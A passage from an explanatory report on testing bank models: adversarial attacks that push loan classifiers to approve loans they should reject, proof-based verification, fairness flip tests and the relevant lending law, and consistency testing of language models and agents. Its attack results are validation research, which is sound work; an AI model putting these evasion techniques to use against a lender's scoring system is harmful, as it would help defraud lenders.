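Later studies used public data, so other researchers can repeat them. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared more than 200 neural networks on five datasets, including one of 1.2 million Lending Club loans. Its attack combines a gradient search with an evolutionary one. On the loan data, the attack follows nine rules and is meant to make the model approve loans that it should reject.

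Five types of network had accuracies of 66% to 70% on the loans before the attack and 0% to 54% under attack. A validator who compared only their accuracy before the attack would have had no reason to prefer the most robust one. Training on attacked records raised one network's accuracy under attack from 8% to 70%, but another's only from 2% to 10%.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to tree ensembles, which many lenders use, and to TabPFN and TabICL, two models pretrained on artificial tables that then learn a new task from a few thousand examples. The table shows the share of Lending Club loans in the attacked class that each model classified correctly. In the last column, the attacked records come from a search on a different model, the neural network VIME.

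| Model | No attack | Attack on the model itself | Records made to fool VIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG (a neural network) | 66.0% | 52.6% | 62.1% |
| Random forest | 64.6% | 27.5% | 6.5% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 67.9% | 10.3% | 10.2% |
| TabICL | 59.6% | 10.2% | 8.8% |
| TabPFN | 59.7% | 9.0% | 9.9% |

Directed search can miss failures. When the search attacked the random forest directly, the forest seemed more than twice as robust as the boosted trees. But the forest did worse than the boosted trees on the records made for VIME, so the direct search must have missed many of the forest's failures.

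A search can also miss failures because it stops too early. When Djilani's group extended its evolutionary search from 50 to 200 rounds on a dataset of phishing websites, the accuracy of TabPFN and TabICL under attack fell by more than half. The extra rounds made little difference on the loan data. A tester should therefore lengthen the search until the result stops changing, and try more than one kind of search.

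Zeng and colleagues measured how much a search's results depend on when it applies the rules. They attacked a neural network trained on Lending Club loans, counted the altered records that changed the prediction and obeyed every rule, and averaged the results over three runs.

| How the search treats the rules | Valid changes of prediction, loans | Valid changes of prediction, online payments |
|---|---|---|
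| Ignores them, and the tester discards invalid records afterwards | 3.7 | 0 |
| Repairs records after each step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 |
| Repairs records and changes only fields an attacker controls | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

On the loan data, the search produced few valid records. A tester who filtered out the invalid records afterwards would have mistaken this shortage for evidence that the model was almost perfectly safe.

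Restricting the search to fields under the attacker's control had opposite effects on the two datasets. In the loan data, it excluded fields where changes often broke a rule, so every successful record was valid. In the online payment data, it excluded most of the fields the model relied on, and the attack nearly always failed.

These counts apply only to a neural network, because the search that repaired records needed gradients. The benchmark also defined the budget as a distance on standardised fields, not in money, so it does not show what an attack would cost.

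### Would a real customer do this?

A developer may object that a directed search finds cases no customer would produce. The Luxembourg study partly supports this objection. In its successful searches, the requested overdraft quickly rose to 100 million currency units, the most the system would authorise. A customer who asked for that much would attract attention whatever the model predicted.

Many of these attacks also assume that the attacker can see inside the model, which no ordinary applicant can. That access is not always necessary, since CoEvA2 needed only the model's output probabilities, and other models also misclassified the records made for VIME.

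These studies also usually assume that the right answer has stayed the same, so they count any change of prediction as a success. But some of these changes are justified, because an applicant who asks for a smaller loan or pays off a card is a better risk.

The main reply to the objection is that applicants and fraudsters adapt. A fault that affects one in 100,000 past applications may stay rare as long as nobody knows about it. If a fraudster finds it, the same trick can appear in hundreds of applications, and the rule of three no longer applies because future applications do not resemble past ones. This is plausible, but the studies here simulated attackers and did not observe real applicants.

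Niewzwaag and colleagues offer some evidence for both sides. They attacked only fields such as income, existing debt and loan purpose, and did moderate damage. Gradient attacks lowered the AUC of three credit models from about 0.90 to between 0.86 and 0.87. Random corruption lowered it to around 0.86, but it did so by pushing some values to the highest or lowest in the data, while the gradient attacks moved each field by at most a tenth of its range.

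The gradient attacks reduced the number of predicted defaults, from about 17,200 to 15,900 for logistic regression, so a lender would have approved more bad loans. Random corruption increased the number, which would have hurt honest applicants.

A failure found by directed search can be useful even if no attacker would exploit it. *PermuteAttack* (2020), a paper on validating credit scorecards, argues that such weaknesses are a model risk issue as well as a security issue.

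The seriousness of such a failure depends mainly on which fields had to change. If applicants supply those fields and the bank does not check them, the bank should treat the failure as a real weakness. If the fields come from the bank's own records, an applicant cannot exploit the failure, but an error in those records could still trigger it. *TabAttackBench* (2025) also considers how noticeable the changes are, including how many fields change and by how much.

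### Proving that no failure exists

In formal verification, the tester states a property precisely, such as "no change within this budget raises the applicant's risk by more than five percentage points". Instead of sampling inputs, a program tries to prove the property for every possible input within the budget. It may succeed, find a counterexample, or run out of time.

For logistic regression, the proof takes one line. The score is a weighted sum of the fields, so the most it can change is the sum, over all fields, of each field's budget times the size of its weight.

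Tree ensembles are harder, but their predictions change only at thresholds. If an applicant's budget crosses 12 thresholds, there are at most 4,096 (2¹²) combinations, and a computer can check them all. An ensemble of 200 trees with eight leaves each has 1,400 thresholds. If a large budget crosses most of them, the program has to rule out whole groups of combinations at once, and in the worst case its running time grows exponentially.

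Ghamizi and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they tried a solver-based attack on public credit data with about half as many fields as the bank's and only simple rules. After 20 hours the solver had found no valid example, but it had not finished, so the result did not prove that none existed.

Developers can make the proof much easier by constraining the model before training. Suppose the predicted risk never falls when a payment is later or smaller, and the tester perturbs no other fields. The predicted risk is then highest when every payment is as late and as small as the budget allows, so a single prediction on that input gives the maximum.

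A verifier can calculate the range of values each neuron in a neural network could take. If a neuron computes 2*a* − 3*b*, with *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.2, its output must lie between 0.2 and 0.9. Repeating this layer by layer gives a guaranteed range for the prediction. The calculation is fast, but it treats the neurons as if they varied independently, so the range is often too wide to prove anything.

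In a ReLU network, each neuron either outputs zero or has an output that rises linearly with its input. An exact method can check both cases for each neuron that might switch between them, but 100 such neurons give about 10³⁰ combinations. Exact proofs are therefore practical mainly for small networks and small input changes. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) notes that methods with provable guarantees often scale poorly to financial data with many fields and different kinds of rules.

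A proof that a model is stable around one applicant does not cover other applicants. If a verifier proves stability around each of 10,000 randomly chosen applicants, stability could still fail for up to 3 in 10,000 applicants from the same population, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. The proofs also cover only the model, not the data it receives, so they would not have caught the Equifax error.

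## Can generated inputs reveal discrimination in a lending model?

Generated inputs can show whether a model treats two otherwise identical applicants differently because of a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that the law restricts lenders from using in their decisions. In a flip test, the tester generates an applicant, changes only that attribute, and compares the model's two decisions. The test's oracle is a metamorphic relation, which requires the decision to stay the same.

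The flip rate is the share of generated applicants for whom the lending decision changes. In this small example, the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 15%.

| Applicant | Risk as a woman | Risk as a man | Does the decision flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 9% | No, approved both times |
| B | 14% | 16% | Yes, refused only as a man |
| C | 17% | 13% | Yes, refused only as a woman |
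| D | 4% | 12% | No, approved both times |
| E | 30% | 31% | No, refused both times |

Two of the five decisions flip, so the flip rate is 40%. This rate doesn't reflect the change for applicant D, whose predicted risk triples without changing the decision. A lender that uses predicted risk to set interest rates would charge the male version of D more, so its tester should also set a limit on how much the predicted risk may change.

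### Themis

An early tool for this test was Themis, which Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) described in *Fairness Testing*. It samples at random:

1. Draw a random value for every field from a list of allowed values.
2. Run the model on this applicant and on every copy that differs only in the protected attribute.
3. Count the applicant as a flip if any copy gets a different decision.
4. Repeat until the margin of error is small enough.

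The margin of error is *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*r*), where *p* is the flip rate so far, *r* is the number of applicants, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a flip rate of about 11%, the tester needs about 3,800 applicants to get within one percentage point. If no decision has flipped, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is too small, and the rule of three gives a better limit.

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 models on two public datasets. The models predicted whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000, or whether clients in a German dataset were good or bad credit risks. Twelve of the models used methods designed to prevent discrimination. One of these, a decision tree trained on the census data to avoid discriminating by sex, still changed its prediction for 11.27% of generated people when their sex changed, and for 38.40% when their race changed.

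On the credit data, flip rates for sex ranged from below 0.01% to 3.98%. The dataset stores sex and marital status in a single field, so these rates do not isolate the effect of sex.

The highest rates also need careful interpretation. One standard model had a flip rate of 98.1% for race and country of birth together. Themis counts a person once if any combination of the two changes the model's answer, and dozens of countries create many chances for that to happen. This rate is therefore not comparable with one for sex, which has only two values in these data.

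### Aequitas

Random sampling finds few examples when flips are rare. Aequitas, from Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay's *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (2018), adds a directed search. It samples at random until it has found some flips, then searches around each one. At each step it moves one unprotected field up or down by one, tests the new applicant, and continues from there. Its most advanced version also chooses fields and directions more often if they have already produced flips. The method assumes that a model treats similar applicants similarly, so that flips occur in clusters.

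The researchers tried the directed search on six models, using only the census data and only sex as the protected attribute. For a model designed to be fair, 70.32% of directed tests were flips, compared with 3.45% of random tests. The researchers estimated that only 3.86% of all possible inputs would flip. The 70.32% measures how well the search finds flips, so a bank should estimate its flip rate from random tests and use directed tests for diagnosis.

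Developers can also use the flips to repair a model. Udeshi and colleagues added some of them to the training data, which lowered the estimated flip rate by an average of 43%. For the model designed to be fair, the rate fell only from 3.86% to 2.89%.

### Later tools found more flips

*Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents ADF, a tool that uses a neural network's gradients to guide the search. ADF starts from a real record and changes the unprotected fields in whichever direction widens the gap between the predictions for two versions of the person, which differ only in protected fields. The paper compares ADF with Aequitas on the census data, the German credit data and records from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign. The model trained on the marketing records predicts whether a client will open a term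 deposit, so it is not a lending model.

| Data and protected attribute | Tool | Different people tried | Flips found | Share that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, sex | Aequitas | 33,137 | 4,996 | 15% |
| German credit, sex | ADF | 312,919 | 73,497 | 23% |
| Bank marketing, age | Aequitas | 32,870 | 8,949 | 27% |
| Bank marketing, age | ADF | 700,285 | 364,758 | 52% |

ADF found about 15 times as many flips on the credit data and 41 times as many on the marketing data. Most of the increase came from trying more people, since the flip rate less than doubled. The credit network's reported accuracy was 100% on a dataset of only 600 records. It had probably memorised them, so its flips may not be typical of a model that a bank has validated.

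### Are the generated applicants realistic?

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Latent Imitator* that early tools could generate unrealistic cases, such as a loan to a 10-year-old. Their tool, LIMI, first trains a generator to imitate real records, then searches the generated records for flips, where changing only the protected attribute changes the model's decision. They scored each tool on how closely its flips matched the real data in the values of each field and the relationships between pairs of fields. On the credit data, with sex as the protected attribute, Aequitas scored 68%, ADF 73% and LIMI 80%. On the marketing data, the scores were 61%, 71% and 81%.

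LIMI's cases are therefore more realistic on average. But the score describes a whole set of records, so a set can score well even if some of its records describe people who could not exist.

Research from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the problem of unrealistic test cases. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) acknowledges that changing protected attributes may create "unrealistic or imaginary" people, and it uses rules of thumb to remove some of them, such as a woman listed as a husband.

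Impossible records can make a fair model look unfair. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) gives an example in which one yes/no field means "male" and another means "female". If the tester changes only one of them, the record describes someone who is both or neither. A model may give a strange answer for that record even though sex does not affect its answer for any real person.

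Impossible records are also a problem for solver-based tools. PyFair, from *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), can sometimes prove that a network has no flips, at least for networks built to be fair. Unless the solver is set up to exclude impossible records, a flip on just one of them could prevent the proof.

A bank can avoid much of this problem by starting from real applications and changing only the protected attribute. The original application in each pair is then realistic, and the bank can check the altered copy against its consistency rules.

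### What if the model never sees the attribute?

The main objection to flip tests is that lenders usually leave attributes such as sex and race out of their models, so the tester has nothing to change and the flip rate is zero by construction. Udeshi and colleagues warn that leaving an attribute out does not prevent discrimination, because other fields can reveal the attribute. For example, if certain ethnic groups live mainly in certain districts, a model can use an applicant's address as a stand-in for ethnicity. Spending patterns could similarly reveal sex or religion.

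Suppose a lender approves every applicant from the north of a city and refuses everyone from the south. The applicants belong to two imaginary races, green and purple. Eighty percent of the green applicants live in the north, but only 30% of the purple ones do. The lender therefore approves 80% of green applicants and 30% of purple ones, yet changing only an applicant's race never changes a decision.

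Generating applicants at random hides the gap in approval rates. If the generator draws race and district independently, half of each group lives in the north, and the lender approves 50% of both groups. To see the gap, the tester needs real applicants or generated ones that preserve the link between race and district.

For some proxies for a protected characteristic, the tester has no valid pair of applicants to compare. For example, an applicant on maternity leave has no male equivalent, so a model that penalised maternity leave could pass every valid flip test.

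The test is still useful for checking that a lender has removed an attribute. The tester should send applications through the whole system, changing every direct sign of the attribute, including titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs". If the decision changes, the information still affects it.

### Changing related fields together

A tester could respond to the objection by changing the stand-in along with the protected attribute. In the example, the tester could make each green applicant purple and draw a new district at random from those of the real purple applicants. This would change the decision for 62% of green applicants.

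That figure is misleading because much of it comes simply from giving applicants new districts. If the tester kept the applicants green and drew their new districts from those of other green applicants, 32% of decisions would still change. The average approval rate is more informative. It falls from 80% to 30% when the tester changes the applicants from green to purple, but a simple comparison of the real applicants had already shown that gap.

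To learn more about individuals, the tester has to estimate what each applicant's record would have been if the protected attribute had been different. A model that would make the same decision in both cases is counterfactually fair, an idea that *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) traces to Kusner and colleagues in 2017. The estimate needs a causal model, which rests on several assumptions:

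- **Direction:** The tester must know which fields the attribute influences. Sex may affect occupation, which affects income, but it does not affect the applicant's date of birth.
- **Size:** The tester must know how much each field would change for this applicant, since an average effect may not apply to her.
- **Hidden causes:** No unrecorded factor may explain the link. For example, a family's region of origin could be related to both its ethnicity and where it settled.
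- **Fairness:** Somebody must decide which influences are acceptable. If a woman's lower income leads to a refusal, the data cannot show whether the lender discriminated or made proper use of income.

*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) automates part of this work with a tool called CausalFT. The tool learns a causal model from the training data, assuming linear relationships and random variation that is not normally distributed. It then finds the field that the protected attribute influences most and lets both differ between the two people in a pair. Adding CausalFT to existing tools revealed more failures in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons.

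Part of that gain may come from a looser definition of failure. If two people differ in both age and marital status, the decision may change only because of marital status, but CausalFT still counts the change as discrimination. When it must create the second person, it chooses the values at random instead of calculating what they would have been. The experiment supports exploring related fields, but it does not show that the pairs represent the same person with a different age or sex.

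These benchmarks may also understate the problem of fields that act as stand-ins for protected attributes. Xiao and colleagues found that protected attributes had average correlations of only 0.05 to 0.10 with other fields in their four datasets. The correlations may be much stronger in the data of a lender that uses postcodes or spending records.

### Flip rates and approval rates

A flip test measures how the model treats an individual, while comparing approval rates measures outcomes for groups. A model can pass either test and fail the other. The first lender below comes from an example by Galhotra and colleagues. The flip rate is calculated assuming that both groups have similar savings.

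| How the lender decides | Green applicants approved | Purple applicants approved | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the 30% of green applicants with the most savings, and a random 30% of purple applicants | 30% | 30% | 42% |
| Approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south | 80% | 30% | 0% |

The first lender would approve the 30% of applicants with enough savings if all applicants were green, and a random 30% if all were purple. Switching an applicant's color would therefore change the decision for 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of applicants, although the approval rates are equal.

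The decision tree that Galhotra's group tested shows the same pattern. Its flip rate for sex was 11.27%, but the gap between men and women was only 0.52 percentage points. About 5.9% of generated people therefore got the better answer only when listed as one sex, and about 5.4% only when listed as the other, so the flips in each direction nearly cancelled out.

Galhotra and colleagues also proved that the gap cannot exceed the flip rate when the test covers every combination of field values equally. The second lender's gap exceeds its flip rate because real applicants are not spread evenly across the city.

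Groups may differ in their ability to repay, so a gap in approval rates does not prove discrimination. A bank can get better evidence by comparing how often it refuses applicants in each group who would have repaid. This requires real repayment outcomes and the applicants' protected attributes, which many lenders do not record. Flip tests require neither, but they usually "report the existence of discriminatory instances", as *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) notes, and do not measure differences between groups.

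### How the law treats each finding

US law distinguishes between disparate treatment, in which a lender treats people differently because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms one group more than another. A flip is evidence of disparate treatment, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 still prohibits. Age is a partial exception, since a statistically sound scoring system may use it as long as age does not count against applicants 62 or older.

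A gap caused by postcodes would usually be a matter of disparate impact. The Act's implementing regulation had included an "effects test" for disparate impact since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule that removed the test from 21 July. The law firm Greenberg Traurig cautions in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may not accept the agency's reading of the Act. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

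Lenders can still face such claims because the rule does not change state laws or the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, as KPMG explains in *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have particularly strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association sued to overturn the federal rule, as Rouzer reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). It was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

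EU law covers both kinds of finding. Directives on race (2000) and sex (2004) apply to services such as credit and prohibit direct discrimination, which a flip would suggest. They also prohibit indirect discrimination, in which a neutral criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage. A lender can defend such a criterion by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. A lender that relied on postcodes would therefore have to justify the resulting gap between ethnic groups, even if it did not intend it. A 2023 directive on consumer credit extends protection to other grounds, including age and disability, and member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026.

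## How are language models and AI agents fuzz tested?

A bank might use a language model to sort complaints, read payslips or answer customers' questions. A tester can fuzz it much as they would a credit model, by altering real inputs and checking the outputs, but text makes both steps harder. The tester cannot measure a change of wording in dollars, and a reply that differs from the original may be just as good. The same prompt (the text given to the model) can also produce different replies on different runs, because most systems choose each word partly at random.

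The survey *Consistency in Language Models* (2025) divides consistency tests into those that alter the input and those that repeat an identical input. A fuzz test needs both, because the repeats show how often the output changes when the input stays the same.

### Mutations for text

The table pairs each common mutation with a metamorphic relation and an oracle.

| Mutation | Example | What should happen | Oracle |
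|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | A complaint says "I was chraged twice" | The category stays the same | Exact label |
| Paraphrase | "The same fee appears two times on my statement" | The category stays the same | Exact label |
| Changed order or layout | The income table moves to the second page of an application | The reader extracts the same income | Extracted number |
| Irrelevant sentence | The complaint also mentions that the customer's daughter starts school on Monday | The category stays the same | Exact label |
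| Another language | A customer asks in Spanish how to dispute a charge | The reply gives the same steps and deadline, in Spanish | Rule check for the deadline, second model as judge for the rest |
| Altered figure | The monthly income on a payslip changes from $4,200 to $2,400 | The extracted income changes to $2,400 | Extracted number |

The test in the last row requires the output to change. Without such a test, a document reader that returned $4,200 for every payslip would appear stable.

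Rule checks suit text that has to meet a fixed standard. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, checked that client messages contained a required disclaimer word for word and that answers about company filings cited the same sources each time. For totals from a database, they allowed a difference of 5%, based on what auditors treat as material. That would be too loose for a model that reads documents, because it would accept $4,020 in place of $4,200, a swap of two digits that changes the amount by only 4.3%.

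A mutation can also change a text's meaning by accident. One wrong letter turns "I can not log in" into "I can now log in", and a classifier would be right to change its label. The tester therefore has to check a sample of the altered texts. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check samples of altered exam questions, and three experts labelled samples of the riskiest kinds, such as those with typing errors or missing words. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the altered question kept all the information needed to answer it.

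Automated tools can also search for prompt wordings that make a model break its safety rules, which is closer to red teaming than to testing for ordinary errors.

### Control runs

Suppose a bank runs its complaint classifier twice on the same 1,000 complaints, then once on copies with typing errors. Compared with the first run, the label changes for 20 complaints (2%) in the repeat and for 70 (7%) in the copies. The typing errors therefore account for about five percentage points. Without the repeat, or control run, a tester would have attributed all seven percentage points to the typing errors.

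The sample size also matters. With 1,000 complaints, the five-point difference has a margin of error of roughly two points at 95% confidence. With 100 complaints, the margin would be nearly six points, so the typing errors might have had no effect.

Running both the original and the altered prompt several times also helps, because a single run of each can't show whether the alteration changed the model's most common answer or only made it less consistent. Suppose the classifier labels a complaint "fees" in nine runs out of ten. If it labels the copy with typing errors "fees" in six runs out of ten, the errors have made the label less consistent, but "fees" is still the most common answer. If it labels the copy "fraud" in nine runs out of ten, the errors have changed the most common answer.

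The control runs must use the same settings as the altered ones. Most systems have a "temperature" setting that controls how randomly each word is chosen, but setting it to zero does not guarantee identical replies. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a test in which a large model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs at temperature zero. The answers varied because the server grouped the requests differently from run to run, which slightly changed the arithmetic.

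Control runs, in which no fault is introduced, can change a study's conclusions. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested AI agents, which are language models that act by calling tools, such as a program that places trades or books travel. Two runs with no faults left a simulated system in the same final state only 63.3% of the time. When a tool timed out once, the final state matched that of a fault-free run 59.6% of the time, a difference too small to rule out chance. Without the control, a tester would have blamed time-outs for the roughly 40% of runs that did not match.

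*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested whether paraphrasing a prompt changed what four models chose to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. The study ran each paraphrase four times at the same reasoning setting as the original. On 262 matched prompts, it found no statistically reliable shift in any model's choices.

### When a second model is the judge

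Exact comparison does not work for a customer assistant, because two correct replies may share few words. Testers often use a second language model to check whether the replies mean the same thing. This is fast and cheap, but the second model also makes errors.

In *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn that a language model used as a judge may share the misconceptions of the model it assesses. They also expect resistance to such judges in banking, because their verdicts are hard to explain. Romanou and colleagues cite research showing that judges rate their own text more highly.

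Judges' labels match people's fairly well on simple questions. In Kraishan's study, the judge labeled whether an agent had treated a tool's result as a problem, and its labels matched a human's in 85.9% of 92 cases. This gives a kappa of 0.69, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa fell to 0.47 when the judge had to choose among three answers instead of two.

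People also disagree with one another. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) compared a judge's verdicts with those of two people on whether an agent had detected a failure. Kappa was 0.78 between the judge and one person, 0.72 between the judge and the other, and 0.75 between the two people. The study still used fixed rules to decide whether an agent passed, and used the judge only to describe the agent's behavior.

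Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort the measurement of a low failure rate. Suppose an assistant's replies actually change in meaning for 2% of repeated prompts and 7% of altered prompts. The judge detects 90% of these changes but also reports a change in 5% of reply pairs that have the same meaning.

| | Real changes | Changes the judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompts | 2% | 6.7% |
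| Altered prompts | 7% | 11.0% |
| Difference | 5 points | 4.3 points |

Nearly three-quarters of the changes reported for repeated prompts are false alarms. Most cancel out when one row is subtracted from the other, because the judge makes the same kind of mistake in both. Control runs therefore correct for much of the judge's error as well as for random variation. They would not help if the judge made more mistakes on altered prompts, for example because it was less accurate in Spanish than in English.

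Sudjianto and colleagues propose a method for deciding which automated verdicts to trust. People first label a sample of replies as good or bad, and the tester uses the labels to convert each automated score into the probability that a person would call the reply good. In a second labelled sample, the tester measures the gap between each probability and the human label, counting good as 1 and bad as 0. With 99 replies in this sample and a confidence level of 90%, the limit is the 90th smallest gap.

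If that gap is 0.3, the tester accepts a reply whose probability is at least 0.7, rejects one whose probability is 0.3 or less, and sends the rest to a person. The method assumes that new replies resemble the labelled ones, so a bank that uses it in a fuzz test should include replies to altered prompts in both samples.

### How much do repeated runs differ?

Khatchadourian and Franco measured how consistently five models performed three financial tasks: answering questions about the annual filings of three large US banks, summarising information for clients, and writing database queries. They ran each model 16 times per task and temperature, for 480 runs in all. Two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Granite 3 8B, gave identical text every time at temperature zero. On the filing questions, Llama 3.3 70B was 75% consistent and Mistral Medium 56%. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, was 12.5% consistent.

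The paper concludes that small models suit regulated work better, but the evidence for this is weak. Its main measure required identical text, so it counted harmless changes of wording as differences. It also could not detect a model that gave the same wrong answer every time. Even when all sixteen runs were identical, the true rate of differences could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

A more recent test, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), compared decisions instead of wording. In July 2026, it ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented cases. In half the cases, an agent had to decide whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate a compliance alert, and in the other half it had to deal with an error in financial data. After the study dropped cases with an invalid run, an average of 95.1% of Terra's decisions and 94.2% of Sonnet's matched the most common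 decision for the case.

These averages make the models look more consistent than they were. A case still scores 67% when one of its three runs differs from the other two. An average of 95.1% therefore means that about 15% of Terra's cases had a run that differed, assuming no case split three ways. Two runs chosen at random would differ on about 10% of the cases, five times the rate in the complaint example.

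*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) found similar variation in a harder task, deciding from simulated data whether investment returns were predictable. Two runs on identical data disagreed 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. The smaller Qwen3-32B was much less consistent, with all three of its runs agreeing on 45% of the samples with no pattern and only 15% of those with a weak one. Each condition had only 20 samples, so these figures are rough.

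A model's average score can stay stable across runs while its individual answers change. *QuantEval* (2026) tested three commercial models on financial questions in three separate runs, and their overall scores varied by less than half a percentage point. Many answers could still have changed, as long as about as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

It is unclear whether newer models are more consistent. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), the older Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same decision in all three runs for 82% of the compliance cases and 84% of the data cases. Sonnet 5's result, converted to the same measure, is about 83% for the two tasks together, so there is no sign of progress. The comparison is rough because the settings differed and the earlier program filled in a default decision when it could not read the agent's answer.

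The same paper explains why the number of runs matters. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs only 43% of the time. So a bank should compare two models only on the same number of runs.

### How much does the wording matter?

Romanou and colleagues made the broadest recent measurement by altering the questions in eight public benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is for the most harmful mutation of its kind, averaged over those six.

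| Model | Typing, spacing and other word errors | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

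Word errors hurt every model, while paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5. But a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied up the questions, making them easier. A bank that tests only with machine-written paraphrases could therefore miss problems caused by real customers' writing.

Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step made it more accurate but not much more robust. The most harmful word errors still lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning.

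The study ran each prompt only once, so it could not separate the effect of the wording from random variation. Choosing the most harmful mutation of each kind also makes the accuracy losses look larger, because chance alone will make one mutation look worst. But a fall in accuracy understates how many answers changed, since some changed from wrong to right. The questions came from general exams, not banking, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

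Newer models seem less sensitive to wording than those of a few years ago, but the evidence is indirect. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points apart. The widest gap for Llama 3.3 70B in the 2026 study was under eight points, but the two studies used different tests. A fairer comparison is between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are the same size and took the same test. The average drop in score over the four kinds of mutation was 5.7 points for Llama 3.1 and 4.2 for Llama 3.3.

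Size also helps, though not reliably. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) summarises earlier work in which larger models were more robust. But among the Qwen models that Romanou and colleagues tested, the one with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) lost more accuracy than the one with 4 billion. Very small models can be fragile. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), a neutral rewording cut Llama-3.2-1B's score on one task from 0.913 to 0.551.

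There is less evidence on how the wording of financial prompts affects a model's output. *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (2024) found that two sets of labels agreed less when the prompt was changed than when the model was rerun with the same prompt. The study used GPT-4 and other models that are now well out of date.

### What bank practitioners recommend

Two papers by people who have worked in bank model validation describe tests like these, under the name "robustness testing".

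In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025), Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues at Wells Fargo, who give their own views and not the bank's, follow the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance. Its 2026 replacement excludes generative AI. For a model that summarises documents, they suggest adding misspellings or swapping in synonyms, then checking that the summary's meaning hasn't changed. Many bank assistants retrieve relevant passages from a set of documents and write an answer from them. To test these systems, the tester can alter the question or reorder the passages. They also suggest sending the same prompt, with the same settings, to the development and production systems.

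Sudjianto and colleagues focus on generating test questions from the bank's documents. Their method converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar passages into topics. It then samples passages from every topic and has a language model write questions about them. Sampling from every topic keeps the test from concentrating on the most common ones. The tester then adds spelling mistakes and slang, misleading or contradictory information, and questions that the documents don't cover. For the last type, the assistant may have to say that it cannot answer.

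They prefer to score the answers with embeddings rather than a model judge because they consider embeddings more transparent. One measure compares each sentence of an answer with the closest sentence of the question and averages the similarities. The average can hide a sentence with low similarity. For example, similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.7. So they suggest using the lowest value when every part of the answer has to be relevant.

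The claim of transparency is debatable, since a neural network also produces the embeddings. Similarity is also an unreliable way to check numbers. "The fee is $25" and "The fee is $52" are nearly identical, so the tester should extract and compare the amounts separately. Both papers are mainly proposals, and neither shows how many faults the tests would find in a bank's working system.

### Fuzzing an agent

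An agent can fail even when the customer's request is clear, because its tools may return errors or bad data. The tester therefore alters both the request and the tools' output, and checks what the agent does.

| Fault | Example | Check on the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted result | A balance lookup returns $12,000 instead of $1,200 | No payment exceeds the real balance |
| Time-out | The bank makes a payment, but the confirmation never reaches the agent | The ledger shows exactly one payment |
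| Duplicate message | The same payment request arrives twice | The ledger shows exactly one payment |
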